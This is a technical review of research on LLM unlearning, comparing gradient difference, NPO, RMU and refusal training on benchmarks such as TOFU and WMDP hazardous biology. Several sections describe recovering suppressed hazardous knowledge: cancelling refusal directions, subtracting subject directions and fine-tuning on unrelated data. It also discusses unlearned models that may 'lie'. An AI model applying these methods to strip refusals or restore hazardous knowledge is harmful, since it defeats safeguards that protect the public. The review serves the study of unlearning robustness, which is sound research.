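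The same model still correctly answered "English" when asked about writing language, while its answer about translations broke down into words joined by hyphens. A single run of gradient difference can therefore leave one fact intact, replace another and garble a third. Shao and colleagues found that examples drift apart during NPO, which suggests that the outcomes differ because the facts in a forget set don't all reach the same stage together.

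The strongest unlearning produces repeated or meaningless tokens. Gradient ascent without a retain term left a Llama model writing "always" in reply to everything, including a question about which city the Acropolis is in. The model scored zero on every measure of remembering the authors it was trained to forget, which would look like perfect forgetting to anyone who didn't read its answers.

A retain term doesn't always prevent this. Xu and colleagues applied plain gradient difference to Llama 2, and GPT-4o rated the fluency of its answers on a scale from 1 to 5. The rating for forgotten questions dropped from 4.90 to 1.01. On questions the model should still have been able to answer, it dropped to 1.39. Li and colleagues' gradient-difference model stayed mostly fluent, but they had tried seven retain weights between 0.5 and 10 and picked the one with the best balance.

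The order from paraphrase to invention to gibberish is partly inferred from comparisons across methods and models. It fits the token distributions and the likelihood curves, but nobody in these experiments increased the strength of gradient difference step by step on one model and recorded which kind of answer each fact produced.

### Giving the probability a destination

A developer can also specify in the objective what should replace the forgotten answer. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (Pang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) does this with smoothed gradient ascent, which matches each example in the forget set with several "normal" ones. A smoothing rate, r, sets how strongly the normal examples count. At r = 0 the method is plain gradient ascent. According to the paper's label weights, a negative r makes the model learn the normal answers while it unlearns the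 forgotten one.

For TOFU, the normal examples were the retained questions and answers most similar to the forgotten ones. If none was similar enough, the researchers used a safe reply such as "I don't know".

They tested the method on three models that had to forget 1% of the authors in TOFU, and measured resemblance to a retrained model by the p-value of the usual TOFU test, where higher is better. In OPT-2.7B, the p-value rose from 0.05 under gradient ascent to 0.40 at r = −4, compared with 0.10 under plain gradient difference. In Phi-1.5B, it rose from 0.05 to 0.10. In Llama 2 7B, it stayed at 0.007 for mildly negative rates and fell below that for strongly negative ones. These are the best results from a sweep over many rates, so a developer who had to choose the rate in advance might do worse.

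Smoothed gradient ascent makes the difference between the two methods partly a matter of degree. When the replacement is "I don't know", its objective includes refusal training. Plain gradient difference includes no refusal training, so it can make a refusal more likely only if the model already favours one.

### Could a refusal be the runner-up?

Chat models have learned to decline some questions, so "I" or "Unfortunately" might already be the second most likely way to begin a response, after the true answer. The squeezing effect would then shift probability to the refusal, just as it shifts probability to a wrong year.

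A refusal that is only one of several alternatives doesn't benefit in the same way. In the earlier WHO example, the refusal token gained probability at first, then declined as "1949" took over. A refusal becomes the most likely output only if it is the leading alternative by the time the fact has lost nearly all its probability.

The position of the fact in the answer probably matters too. TOFU's answers are full sentences, so gradient ascent lowers the probability of "English" after words such as "typically writes her books in", where the realistic alternatives are other languages rather than "I don't know". A refusal is plausible only at the start of the reply, where the correct answer may just repeat the author's name. If the forget set contained one-word answers, the fact and the refusal would be alternatives at the same position, and gradient difference would be more likely to produce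 refusals.

The available measurements address this question only indirectly. Li and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both experimented on chat models, and the answers quoted above are facts, inventions or broken text rather than refusals. These are selected examples, though, so they can't show how often a refusal replaces the original answer. Xu and colleagues say that the runner-up in Llama 2 could still lead to a sensitive answer, which suggests that it wasn't a refusal in the case they plotted.

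None of these experiments measured how likely a refusal was before unlearning and then checked whether it became the most likely reply. The claim that a refusal becomes most likely when it starts out second is therefore an inference from the logit rule. An experimenter could test it by ranking the possible openings of the reply to each forget question by likelihood, running gradient difference, and checking whether the model refuses mainly on the questions where a refusal had ranked second.

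## Does the unlearned model say that it does not know?

Gradient difference could make a refusal the most likely reply if it was already a close second. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) measured how often models declined to answer questions about hazardous biology after unlearning with nine methods. After gradient difference and similar methods, the models almost never declined when answering in their own words. Some of them often picked "I don't know" from a list of options, but they picked an irrelevant sentence just as often when it replaced that option.

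### The nine methods

Five of the methods use gradient ascent: gradient difference (GradDiff), NPO, SimNPO, and versions of GradDiff and NPO with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). SAM computes each forget update at slightly shifted weights, so the forgetting is more likely to last if someone later changes the weights a little. The paper sometimes labels models "GA", for gradient ascent, but its training notes list them as GradDiff, so they had a retain term.

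Gu and colleagues downloaded most of the gradient-ascent models. The ones based on Zephyr-7B, a chat model, probably came from *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (Fan, Jia and colleagues, 2025), because the MMLU scores of four models match across the two papers. Fan and colleagues ran gradient difference for 125 steps, with plain text about biosecurity as the forget set and Wikipedia text as the retain set.

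Three other methods scramble what the model computes on forget text. RMU scrambles the internal activations, and BLUR is a variant of RMU designed to better protect retained abilities. ME+GD trains the model to spread its probability as evenly as possible over all tokens on the forget set, and uses ordinary gradient descent on the retain set.

The ninth method, IDK+AP, is refusal training. To make the training data, the researchers had another language model write questions from the biology texts and paired each question with one of ten refusals.

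### How the researchers measured declining

The rejection rate is the share of free-form questions about the forgotten topic that the model declines to answer. Gu and colleagues measured it on about 1,200 biology questions from WMDP, using two prompts. In one, they told the model only that it was a helpful assistant, and in the other they also reminded it to refuse if it didn't know the answer or wasn't confident.

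A program counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I don't know" or a word such as "sorry" or "unclear". The researchers checked the program against GPT-4.1-mini on 4,000 replies. It caught 90.6% of the refusals that GPT-4.1-mini identified. It also wrongly flagged 2.3% of the other replies, so a measured refusal rate of one or two percent is hard to distinguish from zero.

After each refusal, the researchers asked, "Are you really sure you don't know the answer to this question?" They counted the refusal as stable if the model said yes or declined again. A model that says yes to everything would get a perfect score on this measure, so a high score doesn't mean much by itself.

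The researchers also gave the models multiple-choice questions with a fifth option, E, "I don't know", and recorded how often each model chose it. They then replaced "I don't know" with an irrelevant sentence, such as "I like the weather in California", and counted again. A model that picks E because of what it means should pick it much less often after the replacement.

### Almost no refusals after gradient difference

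The most complete results are for Llama 3 8B. (This model appears as Qwen3-8B in one passage of the appendix, but as Llama 3 in the results table and the description of the experiments.) All figures are percentages.

| Training | Accuracy on WMDP biology | Free-form questions declined | Refusals that survived a second question | Chose "I don't know" | Chose the irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
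| None (original model) | 71.1 | 5.9 | 94.1 | 12.1 | 2.4 |
| Gradient difference | 27.8 | 0.2 | 12.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| NPO | 27.7 | 0.2 | 0 | 71.0 | 71.1 |
| SimNPO | 28.4 | 0 | none to test | 57.2 | 57.2 |
| NPO with SAM | 26.4 | 0 | none to test | 57.1 | 57.1 |
| Refusal training (IDK+AP) | 70.7 | 15.0 | 35.5 | 9.8 | 1.9 |

Gradient difference lowered the model's accuracy almost to the level of guessing, yet its rejection rate fell from 5.9% to 0.2%. On Zephyr, models unlearned with gradient ascent or one of the scrambling methods also had low rejection rates, even when reminded that they could refuse.

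The original Llama 3 chose option E five times as often when that option was "I don't know" as when it was an irrelevant sentence, so the option's meaning affected the model's choice. After unlearning with gradient difference, the model almost never chose E with either wording.

### A preference for option E

After NPO, the model chose option E on 71% of the questions, both when E was "I don't know" and when it was the sentence about the weather. If the model had been choosing E to express ignorance, the rate should have dropped when E became the weather sentence, so the 71% reflects a bias toward answering E.

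Models that have not undergone unlearning also have such habits. The small chat models in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) picked whichever letter came first about 95% of the time, regardless of the options' content. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), which tests models on legal multiple-choice questions with the question hidden, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the last option 45% of the time and the first only 8%. Its accuracy ranged from 12% to 65% depending on the correct answer's position.

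The results for NPO with SAM suggest that the habit depended on the format of the prompt. Gu and colleagues list seven formats. Four of them label the last option with a capital "E", and the other three use lowercase letters or the names of Greek letters. A model that always chose the last option in four formats and never in the other three would have an average of 4/7, or 57.14%, and a standard deviation of

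√(4/7 × 3/7) = 49.49%

These are exactly the average and standard deviation in the paper's table, and SimNPO's figures are almost the same. The simplest explanation is that these models preferred the capital letter "E", rather than the last position, regardless of the question. This is an inference from the arithmetic, since the paper doesn't give separate results for each format.

The researchers also moved the special option randomly among the five positions. A model that always answers E would then choose "I don't know" 20% of the time, because that option appears at E in one fifth of the questions. It would choose the irrelevant sentence equally often when that replaces "I don't know".

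| Training | Chose "I don't know", shuffled (%) | Chose the irrelevant sentence, shuffled (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 9.9 | 3.7 |
| Gradient difference | 19.7 | 17.9 |
| NPO | 19.2 | 17.7 |
| SimNPO | 20.8 | 19.9 |
| RMU | 18.3 | 15.5 |
| Refusal training (IDK+AP) | 22.4 | 19.6 |

A model that guessed at random would also score 20% here, so the shuffled test alone can't distinguish guessing from a fixed habit. The unshuffled test can, because a random guesser would have chosen E 20% of the time, and NPO chose it 71% of the time. For gradient difference, the 1.8-point gap between the two columns could be chance if the researchers asked each of the 1,273 questions once.

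Gradient difference caused different habits in the two models. It was among the methods that often led Zephyr to choose E, but it almost never led Llama 3 to do so. An experimenter who tested only Zephyr and didn't replace the option's text could easily have concluded that gradient difference teaches a model to admit ignorance.

### A confident first token

Gu and colleagues looked for the cause in the probabilities of the first token of each answer. They computed its entropy,

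H = −Σ p log p

where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and it rises as the probability spreads out. With four equally likely tokens it is 1.39. With one token at 0.97 and three at 0.01, it is about 0.17.

After gradient ascent, entropy dropped sharply and the highest scores went to a few tokens, often rare or irrelevant ones. The RMU model and the original model had no such extreme peaks. The squeezing effect predicts this concentration.

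The researchers say the concentration occurs because the loss in gradient ascent has no upper limit. They apply the same explanation to NPO, but it fails there because NPO's loss approaches zero as the likelihood of the forgotten text falls. The low entropy they measured after NPO must have another cause, perhaps the effect of many updates on shared weights.

Low entropy is compatible with admitting ignorance, since a model that began every reply with "I don't know" would also have very low entropy at the first token. The measurement does show that the models didn't choose E out of uncertainty about the other four options. High entropy doesn't produce refusals. ME+GD trains the model to be as uncertain as possible about the next token, yet the resulting Zephyr model declined only 3.6% of the free-form questions.

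### The contrast with refusal training

The refusal-trained Llama 3 differed from the gradient-difference model on almost every measure. It declined 15% of the free-form questions, and its multiple-choice accuracy was 70.7%, almost the same as before training. It also chose the fifth option far more often when that option read "I don't know". If gradient difference were only an indirect form of refusal training, we would expect it to produce a model more like this one.

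Refusal training also raised Zephyr's rejection rate and again left accuracy high. Gu and colleagues conclude that the training masks knowledge without removing it. That conclusion is hard to dispute for these multiple-choice questions, since the model still answers them correctly.

The 15% rejection rate for Llama 3 is lower than one might expect after five passes through training data full of refusals. One possible reason is that the researchers trained on multiple-choice questions and measured refusals on free-form ones. Some training replies also expressed unwillingness, such as "I cannot provide information about biological weapons or bioterrorism." The counting program accepted phrases like "I can't answer" too, so the rejection rate doesn't separate refusals for safety reasons from statements of ignorance.

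The refusal-trained Llama 3 model kept only about a third of its refusals after the second question. This may not be further evidence that it still knew the answers, because a model can apparently abandon a refusal whether or not it could have answered the question. In another experiment, a Zephyr model received refusal training after RMU had lowered its accuracy on the forgotten material. It declined 63.4% of the questions, then took back well over half of those refusals.

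### Training an unlearned model to decline

Gu and colleagues also developed a method, ReVa, that makes unlearned models more likely to admit ignorance. They begin with a model that has gone through RMU and ask it 20 questions that it can't answer, such as how many neurons are in the brain of a particular man named John Smith. They record the model's activations just before it starts to reply and average them over the 20 questions. The resulting vector, r, represents the model's internal state when it is about to say that it doesn't know. (Other researchers have used a similar vector, the refusal direction, to control refusals in chat models.)

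ReVa then trains the model to move its activations on forget text towards this vector. For each token in the forget text, the loss is

‖h − c r‖²

where h is the activation at a chosen layer and c is a scaling factor, which the researchers set to 0.8. A retain term protects the model's other abilities. This is RMU's loss with the refusal vector in place of a random one. The 18th of Zephyr's 32 layers worked best, and training took about six minutes, compared with three and a half hours for IDK+AP.

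| Zephyr model | Free-form questions declined (%) | Declined twice (%) | Chose "I don't know" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.9 | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| RMU | 1.4 | 0.2 | 8.8 |
| BLUR | 8.8 | 6.6 | 5.7 |
| ME+GD | 3.6 | 3.1 | 9.2 |
| RMU, then refusal training | 63.4 | 26.2 | 19.3 |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9 | 45.4 | 7.2 |
| BLUR, then ReVa | 64.3 | 63.0 | 9.2 |

RMU and the other scrambling methods produced few refusals. Adding ReVa to RMU raised the rejection rate from about 1% to 61%, while accuracy on the biology questions stayed near 31% and general knowledge was almost unchanged. So a model can forget, in the sense of failing the test, without saying that it doesn't know, and the researchers had to train it separately to say so.

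ReVa's effect is also limited. When the researchers kept asking rephrased questions, the rejection rate fell from 64% in the first round to 25% in the fifth. ReVa also hardly affected multiple-choice answers, where the model chose "I don't know" 7% of the time in one table and 3% in another.

When the researchers applied ReVa without RMU, accuracy stayed at its original level and the rejection rate was only 2.4%. They call this superficial refusal, but the table shows hardly any refusal. They haven't explained why the vector has a large effect only after RMU.

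ReVa's refusals may also be inaccurate, since RMU may only have suppressed the facts. Gu and colleagues didn't test whether further training would bring the facts back, which they list as a limitation. This uncertainty also makes "lie" in the paper's title questionable, because a model that invents an answer after losing the fact is wrong but not necessarily hiding anything.

### Does this apply to gentler unlearning?

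Many of the gradient-ascent models were close to collapse. On Zephyr, gradient difference cut correct answers on a set of general-knowledge questions from 1,591 to 53, and the model followed none of the instructions in a separate test. Three other models, trained with NPO or SAM, also scored exactly 53, which suggests that meaningless output scores 53. We can't learn much from the lack of refusals in a model that can no longer write a useful sentence.

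The same Zephyr model still scored 43% on MMLU. Standard scoring for such tests compares the probabilities of the answer letters, as *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* explains, so a model can score above chance without being able to write an answer. Researchers who monitor damage only with MMLU could therefore miss the collapse.

Two models in the study were less damaged. Llama 3 unlearned with gradient difference followed instructions 90% of the time, though its general-knowledge score fell from 1,720 to 505. It almost never declined to answer. Zephyr unlearned with SimNPO followed instructions 95% of the time and answered 1,332 general-knowledge questions correctly. After shuffling, it chose "I don't know" and the irrelevant sentence about equally often. Collapse therefore can't explain every failure to admit ignorance. But neither model is a clear example of gentle unlearning with gradient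 difference, since the Llama 3 model lost 18 points on MMLU and the Zephyr model used SimNPO.

An unlearned model may also fail to say that it doesn't know when it has lost knowledge that the developer didn't intend to remove. Ko et al. (2025), in *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, generated questions that the original models could answer and found that the unlearned models gave irrelevant or nonsensical replies to as many as 98.7% of them.

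Fan and colleagues used plain text as the forget data, so the forget term never acted on the start of a reply to a question, where a refusal could have been the next most likely response. The low rejection rate on Zephyr therefore doesn't show what gradient difference would do with a forget set of questions and short answers. The main experiments also covered only one subject, hazardous biology.

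A model can learn to refuse even when refusal is not part of its training objective. Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez (2026) found this with reinforcement learning in *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability*. They had chat models write several replies to each question about a famous person and rewarded replies that avoided a list of words associated with that person. After training, the median share of replies that declined or avoided the topic was 98% for a model with 0.5 billion parameters, 99% at 1.5 billion, 73% at 3 billion and 18% at 7 billion.

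In this kind of training, the model's own replies determine what it can learn. A refusal contains none of the forbidden words, so whenever the model happens to refuse, the reward makes refusals more likely. Gradient difference never scores the model's own replies, so it can't reward refusals this way.

Balbastre and colleagues also show why we can't tell from a low forgetting score whether a model has learned to refuse. With the 3-billion-parameter model, a reward for refusing lowered the score on RWKU's forget questions by 0.26, and a reward that discouraged refusing lowered it by 0.22. The median share of replies that declined or avoided the topic was 100% with the first reward and 33% with the second.

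## Is a refusal mechanism hiding the fact inside the model?

Models unlearned with gradient difference rarely say that they don't know, but the part of the network that normally produces refusals could still be blocking the fact while the model writes something else. Researchers can test this by disabling refusal and checking whether the facts come back. The only attempt on a gradient-difference model gave no usable result because unlearning had damaged the model too badly. Evidence from other methods and from ordinary chat models mostly suggests that refusal isn't what hides the facts, but this evidence is weaker than it first looks.

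### The refusal direction

As a chat model processes a request, each layer produces a long list of numbers, its activations, which we can treat as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged these points over a set of harmful requests and over a set of harmless ones. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

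r = average(harmful requests) − average(harmless requests)

The experiments covered 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. Removing the part of the activations along the direction r sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding r made the models refuse harmless ones. With r added, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Because removing r reduced refusals and adding it caused them, r seems to control refusals and not merely accompany them.

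In *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) point to a finding that post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a chat assistant, shifts the refusal direction but largely preserves where the model stores facts. They conclude that developers need different unlearning objectives for different targets. In their own experiments, an objective designed for hazardous knowledge cut toxic language by 2–3%, while one designed for toxicity cut it by 6–24%.

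Du, Li and colleagues (2025) reported this finding in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*. They gave models pairs of true and false statements, copied activations from the true statement's run into the false one's, and recorded where this moved the model's verdict towards "true". For Llama 3.1 8B, the resulting maps for the raw model and the chat model had a correlation of at least 0.98 on all seven datasets. But the two models' refusal directions were very different. Cancelling the chat model's own refusal direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, while cancelling the raw model's direction in the chat model cut them only to 95%.

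So a developer could plausibly add a refusal and leave the fact in place. But Du and colleagues compared models before and after ordinary post-training, not unlearning, so their maps don't show where gradient difference acts. Their results also mean an experimenter can't reuse the original model's refusal direction after unlearning without checking that it still works.

### Six unlearned models

Suppose an unlearned model still holds the WHO's founding year, but its refusal mechanism blocks the answer. Cancelling the refusal direction should bring accuracy on such questions back towards its original level. If accuracy doesn't change, either something else is blocking the fact or the fact is gone, and the test doesn't show which. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) had already compared unlearning with safety training in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* and concluded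 that current unlearning methods largely obscure hazardous knowledge instead of erasing it.

A small project from a short AI safety training programme ran the test on six versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct. It was posted online in 2026 and has not been peer reviewed. Other groups had already unlearned WMDP's biology material from the six models, using a different method for each. Four methods were gradient difference, NPO, RMU and refusal training (IDK-AP). The other two were NPO and RMU, each combined with ILU, an addition meant to keep later training from undoing the forgetting. Before unlearning, Llama 3 refused 98% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test set, and answered 73.2% of the biology questions correctly.

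The experimenter estimated a refusal direction for each unlearned model, then tested whether cancelling it stopped the refusals on requests not used in the estimate. The experimenter also cancelled random directions as a control, because any disturbance of the activations might change the score.

| Model | Effect of cancelling the refusal direction on refusals | Effect on biology accuracy |
|---|---|---|
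| RMU with ILU | Fell from 98% to 0% | No recovery |
| RMU | Fell only partly | No clean test |
| Refusal training (IDK-AP) | The model refused nothing to begin with | No clean test |
| Gradient difference | Fell, but the model was too degraded to interpret | No clean test |
| NPO, with and without ILU | The models were too degraded to measure | No clean test |

Only the model trained with RMU and ILU had a refusal direction that clearly worked. Switching off its refusals didn't restore its biology score, and the 95% confidence interval excluded gains of more than 1.4 percentage points. Unlearning had lowered the score by about 39 points, so this direction could account for at most about 4% of the loss.

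RMU doesn't use gradient ascent, so its result can't replace the missing result for gradient difference. The gradient-difference version of Llama 3 that Gu and colleagues tested was less damaged and may be coherent enough to provide that result.

The project also lacked a positive control: a model known to hide facts behind refusals, on which the test should succeed. The refusal-trained model was the obvious candidate, but it had stopped refusing harmful requests and scored only 35% on biology. Gu and colleagues' refusal-trained Llama 3 kept nearly all its accuracy, so the two models must have been trained quite differently, despite their similar labels.

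### What a multiple-choice score can miss

The project measured recovery by comparing the probabilities that each model gave to the four answer options, which don't include "I don't know". If a model gives a refusal a probability of 0.95, the correct option 0.03 and the other three options a combined 0.02, the scoring ignores the refusal and counts the question as correct. A fact hidden behind an ordinary refusal would therefore show up in the score before anyone cancelled anything.

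The 34% score for RMU with ILU already suggests that the model is doing more than starting its reply with a refusal. Cancelling the refusal direction could raise the score only if the refusal mechanism had also changed which of the four options ranked first.

In an ordinary chat model, that ranking seems nearly independent of refusal. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave WMDP questions to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had not undergone unlearning. They asked each question once with the four options and ten times as an open question. The model refused about 10% of the time when the questions were open and almost never when it had to give a letter. It chose the right letter about as often on questions it usually refused in open form as on those it never refused.

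The researchers also used cosine similarity to measure how closely the activations lined up with the refusal direction. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

| Input to Llama 3.1 8B | Cosine similarity with the refusal direction |
|---|---|
| Plainly harmful requests | about 0.34 |
| WMDP questions the model mostly refused, in open form | 0.11–0.12 |
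| The same questions with four options | 0.035–0.038 |
| Harmless requests | about 0.03 |

With four options, the hazardous questions scored almost the same as harmless requests on this measure. Cancelling the refusal direction made refusals less likely on the open questions but barely changed the probabilities of the correct letters. Most of the difference between the open and four-option questions came from the instruction to reply with a single letter. On questions the model usually refused, adding that instruction to the four options cut the probability of a refusal's first token from about 0.5 to about 0.05. The instruction had the same effect in a second model, Qwen3-8B, but the differences in cosine similarity were much smaller.

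A chat model with intact facts and working refusals would thus also show no gain in the six-model project's test. The result is still evidence against the idea that the refusal mechanism corrupts the model's choice between options, but it provides little evidence about whether refusal blocks the fact in free answers. To test that, an experimenter would have to ask open questions with the refusal direction cancelled and grade the model's answers.

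The test may also have targeted the wrong kind of refusal. The project checked its directions on harmful requests, to which a model typically responds by saying it won't help, but saying "I don't know" may depend on other directions. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) estimated separate directions for 11 sets of prompts that a model might decline, including prompts that were harmful, too vague to answer or asked for things the model couldn't do. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly perpendicular.

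When Joad and colleagues cancelled the direction for safety refusals, those refusals fell sharply, but the models still declined roughly 30–50% of the vague or unsupported requests. A direction estimated from a mixture of all 11 sets suppressed refusals much more broadly. None of the sets consists of questions about forgotten facts, but an unlearned model could have learned to claim ignorance in a way that cancelling the safety-refusal direction would not remove.

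### Suppression tied to the subject

The six-model project also looked for suppression unrelated to refusal, using a second test borrowed from *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, a 2024 post by Arditi and Chughtai. They argue that RMU mostly works by adding "junk" to the activations when the text is hazardous. Removing the junk made their model coherent again and restored much of the lost knowledge, though not all of it.

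The direction used in this test is the difference between the original and unlearned models' average activations on text about the forgotten subject. For the third test, the experimenter trained each unlearned model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and then asked the biology questions again. All figures are percentages. The starting scores varied by up to 0.3 points between tests.

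| Model | Biology at the start | Biology with the subject direction cancelled | Biology after mathematics training | MMLU before and after mathematics training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.0 | 53.9 | 69.5 | 62.5, 59.2 |
| RMU with ILU | 34.3 | 57.9 | 57.8 | 65.3, 59.4 |
| NPO | 26.6 | 56.4 | 49.3 | 54.6, 52.8 |
| NPO with ILU | 27.2 | No confirmed gain | 44.3 | 54.7, 57.1 |
| Refusal training (IDK-AP) | 34.9 | 42.1 | 40.4 | 47.3, 41.1 |
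| Gradient difference | 26.4 | No confirmed gain | 54.1 | 24.9, 54.7 |

RMU with ILU is the most informative case because it also gave a clear result on refusal. Cancelling its refusal direction added at most 1.4 points, while cancelling the subject direction added 23.6. Random directions produced no comparable gain, and general knowledge stayed about the same. The model evidently still held much of the biology, but a disturbance linked to the subject of the text kept it from choosing the right options.

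Some of this recovery may be superficial. The experimenter read a small sample of the explanations given with newly correct answers and found that they supported the chosen option in 40% of cases for RMU and 47% for RMU with ILU. The rest were incoherent, contradicted the answer or didn't support it. Even on questions these models had answered correctly all along, their explanations supported the answer only 63% and 60% of the time, so general damage from unlearning accounts for part of the problem. NPO's gain of almost 30 points is less credible, because that model wrote incoherent text whatever the question.

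For gradient difference, the experimenter tried 16 ways of estimating the subject direction, and none produced a confirmed gain. Unlike RMU, gradient ascent may not leave one simple pattern that an experimenter can subtract. The model may also have been too damaged to benefit, and the test can't separate these explanations.

### Mathematics training and the gradient-difference model

After training on school mathematics, the gradient-difference model's biology score rose by 27.7 points, and its score on MMLU, which covers many subjects, rose by 29.8 points from chance level (24.9%). This suggests that the training repaired the model's general ability to answer multiple-choice questions rather than removing a barrier around biology. By contrast, the RMU model's biology score rose by 41.4 points while its MMLU score fell slightly.

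Even if the training repaired the model's general abilities, the recovery is still evidence against complete removal. School mathematics problems teach practically no biology, so any biological knowledge behind the 54.1% score must already have been in the weights. It is unclear how much of the score reflects such knowledge, because a repaired model can also rule out implausible options by general reasoning.

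Feng, Xu and colleagues, in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, warn that some recovery tests add substantial new information to the model, which could make a successful removal look like suppression. Training on mathematics carries fairly little risk of this, but it is a poor test for a model this badly damaged, because almost any sensible training might restore its ability to answer questions. Training on related facts, as Deeb and Roger do, is a more direct way to look for the missing knowledge, but it also requires a model that still works.

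### Gradient ascent can destroy refusals

Sweeney (2026), in *Revocable Learned State via Process Sidecars*, found that gradient ascent made refusals less likely. If gradient difference were an indirect form of refusal training, it should make refusals more likely, or at least preserve existing ones. Sweeney first trained small chat models on invented secret codes, each linked to a project name, then trained them to refuse questions about the same projects. Finally, he tried to remove the codes without losing the refusals.

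He measured the strength of a refusal by its margin, m, which is the log-probability of a refusing reply minus that of a complying one. He then compared the edited model with a reference model that had received the same refusal training but had never seen the codes:

Closure = (m of the edited model − m before the edit) / (m of the reference model − m before the edit)

A closure of 1 means the edited model refuses as firmly as the reference model, and 0 means the edit didn't change how firmly it refuses. A negative closure means it refuses less firmly than before the edit.

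| Method | Model | Closure |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, six settings | Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | −15 to −33 |
| Gradient ascent, six settings | Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | −33 to −55 |
| Gradient ascent, default setting, five runs | Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | −43.4 on average |
| Gradient ascent, one run | Qwen 3.5, 9 billion parameters | −38.7 |
| NPO | Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | −1.33 on average |

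The default setting included ordinary gradient descent on both the public skills and the refusals, so it resembles gradient difference with refusals in the retain set. It still damaged the refusals. NPO damaged them far less, and RMU barely changed them but left the secret codes easy to identify.

Sweeney explains the direction of the effect with a standard approximation. Let L be the loss on the refusal data, g its gradient and H the matrix that describes its curvature. If unlearning moves the weights by a small amount α in direction d, then

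Change in L ≈ α(g · d) + ½α²(dᵀHd)

Refusal training has already brought L close to a minimum, so g is almost zero and the first term is negligible. The second term is positive whenever the loss curves upwards along d. In that case, a gradient ascent step meant to erase a secret can also raise the loss on refusals. We can predict from this that refusals will get worse, but not by how much.

The large negative numbers may exaggerate the loss of refusals. Closure is a ratio, so a small gap between the starting model and the reference model can turn a moderate loss into a large figure. A lower margin also doesn't prove that the model now reveals anything, because a model that writes gibberish might give both replies tiny probabilities. Sweeney used gradient ascent here as a baseline for his own editing method, which he designed to preserve refusals.

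Methods other than gradient ascent can also make a model lose its refusals. In the six-model project, the RMU model refused fewer harmful requests than the original Llama 3, and refusal training on biology questions lowered that refusal rate from 98% to zero. Only RMU with ILU clearly kept its refusals.

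## What does refusal training leave behind?

Refusal training preserves much of the fact's likelihood. It makes a refusal the most probable way to begin a reply, but its loss has no term for what the model would write if it began differently. On the TOFU benchmark, refusal-trained models almost entirely stopped giving the answers they were meant to forget but still assigned them high probabilities. They also tended to decline questions they should have answered.

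### The refusal competes at the start of the reply

Suppose a model begins its answer to the WHO question with "The" 90% of the time and gives "1948" a probability of 0.80 after "The WHO was founded in". Training it to reply "I'm not sure" lowers the probability of starting with "The", say to 0.01. The year could not come next at any point in that refusal, so the training does not directly lower the probability of "1948". The full answer becomes 90 times less likely, but if someone types its opening words for the model, "1948" still has a probability of 0.80 unless the training has changed it through shared weights.

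If the answer is a single token, the refusal and the year compete for probability at the same position. The table continues the earlier four-token example of refusal training past its first step, again with η = 1.

| Steps of refusal training | "1948" (true) | "1949" (runner-up) | "1945" | "I" (refusal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.120 | 0.050 | 0.030 |
| 1 | 0.607 | 0.180 | 0.080 | 0.134 |
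| 4 | 0.144 | 0.088 | 0.050 | 0.718 |
| 7 | 0.064 | 0.045 | 0.028 | 0.863 |

The true year's logit falls fastest because the downward push on a token is proportional to its probability. The true year starts out almost 7 times as likely as "1949" and ends up about 1.4 times as likely, but the order of the years stays the same. Two logits fall at the same rate once their tokens are equally probable, so the true year can't drop below the runner-up. Under gradient ascent from the same start, the true year ended up last.

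### High probability behind a refusal

*A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) calls gradient ascent and NPO "untargeted" because neither specifies a replacement answer, and calls refusal training "targeted". It compares the two approaches on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model that had learned about the TOFU authors.

They used two scores that run from 0 to 1. ROUGE measures how much of the true answer's wording appears in the model's reply, in the same order. The other score is the average probability the model assigns to each token of the true answer, given the correct text before it.

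| Authors to forget | Method | Forgotten answers: wording | Forgotten answers: probability | Retained answers: wording | Retained answers: probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Gradient difference | 0.42 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| 1% | Refusal training | 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.94 |
| 1% | Refusal training with answer preservation | 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| 5% | Gradient difference | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
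| 5% | Refusal training | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| 5% | Refusal training with answer preservation | 0.03 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| 10% | Gradient difference | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| 10% | Refusal training | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.14 | 0.83 |
| 10% | Refusal training with answer preservation | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

When the model had to forget 1% of the authors, refusal training removed almost all of the true wording from its replies but left the true answers with a probability of 0.72. Gradient difference did nearly the reverse, making the true answers unlikely but leaving a wording score of 0.42. A model that had never seen those authors scored 0.41, probably by repeating words from the questions, so this score alone doesn't show a leak. But in a separate check, 30% of replies after gradient difference still implied the correct answer, compared with none after refusal training.

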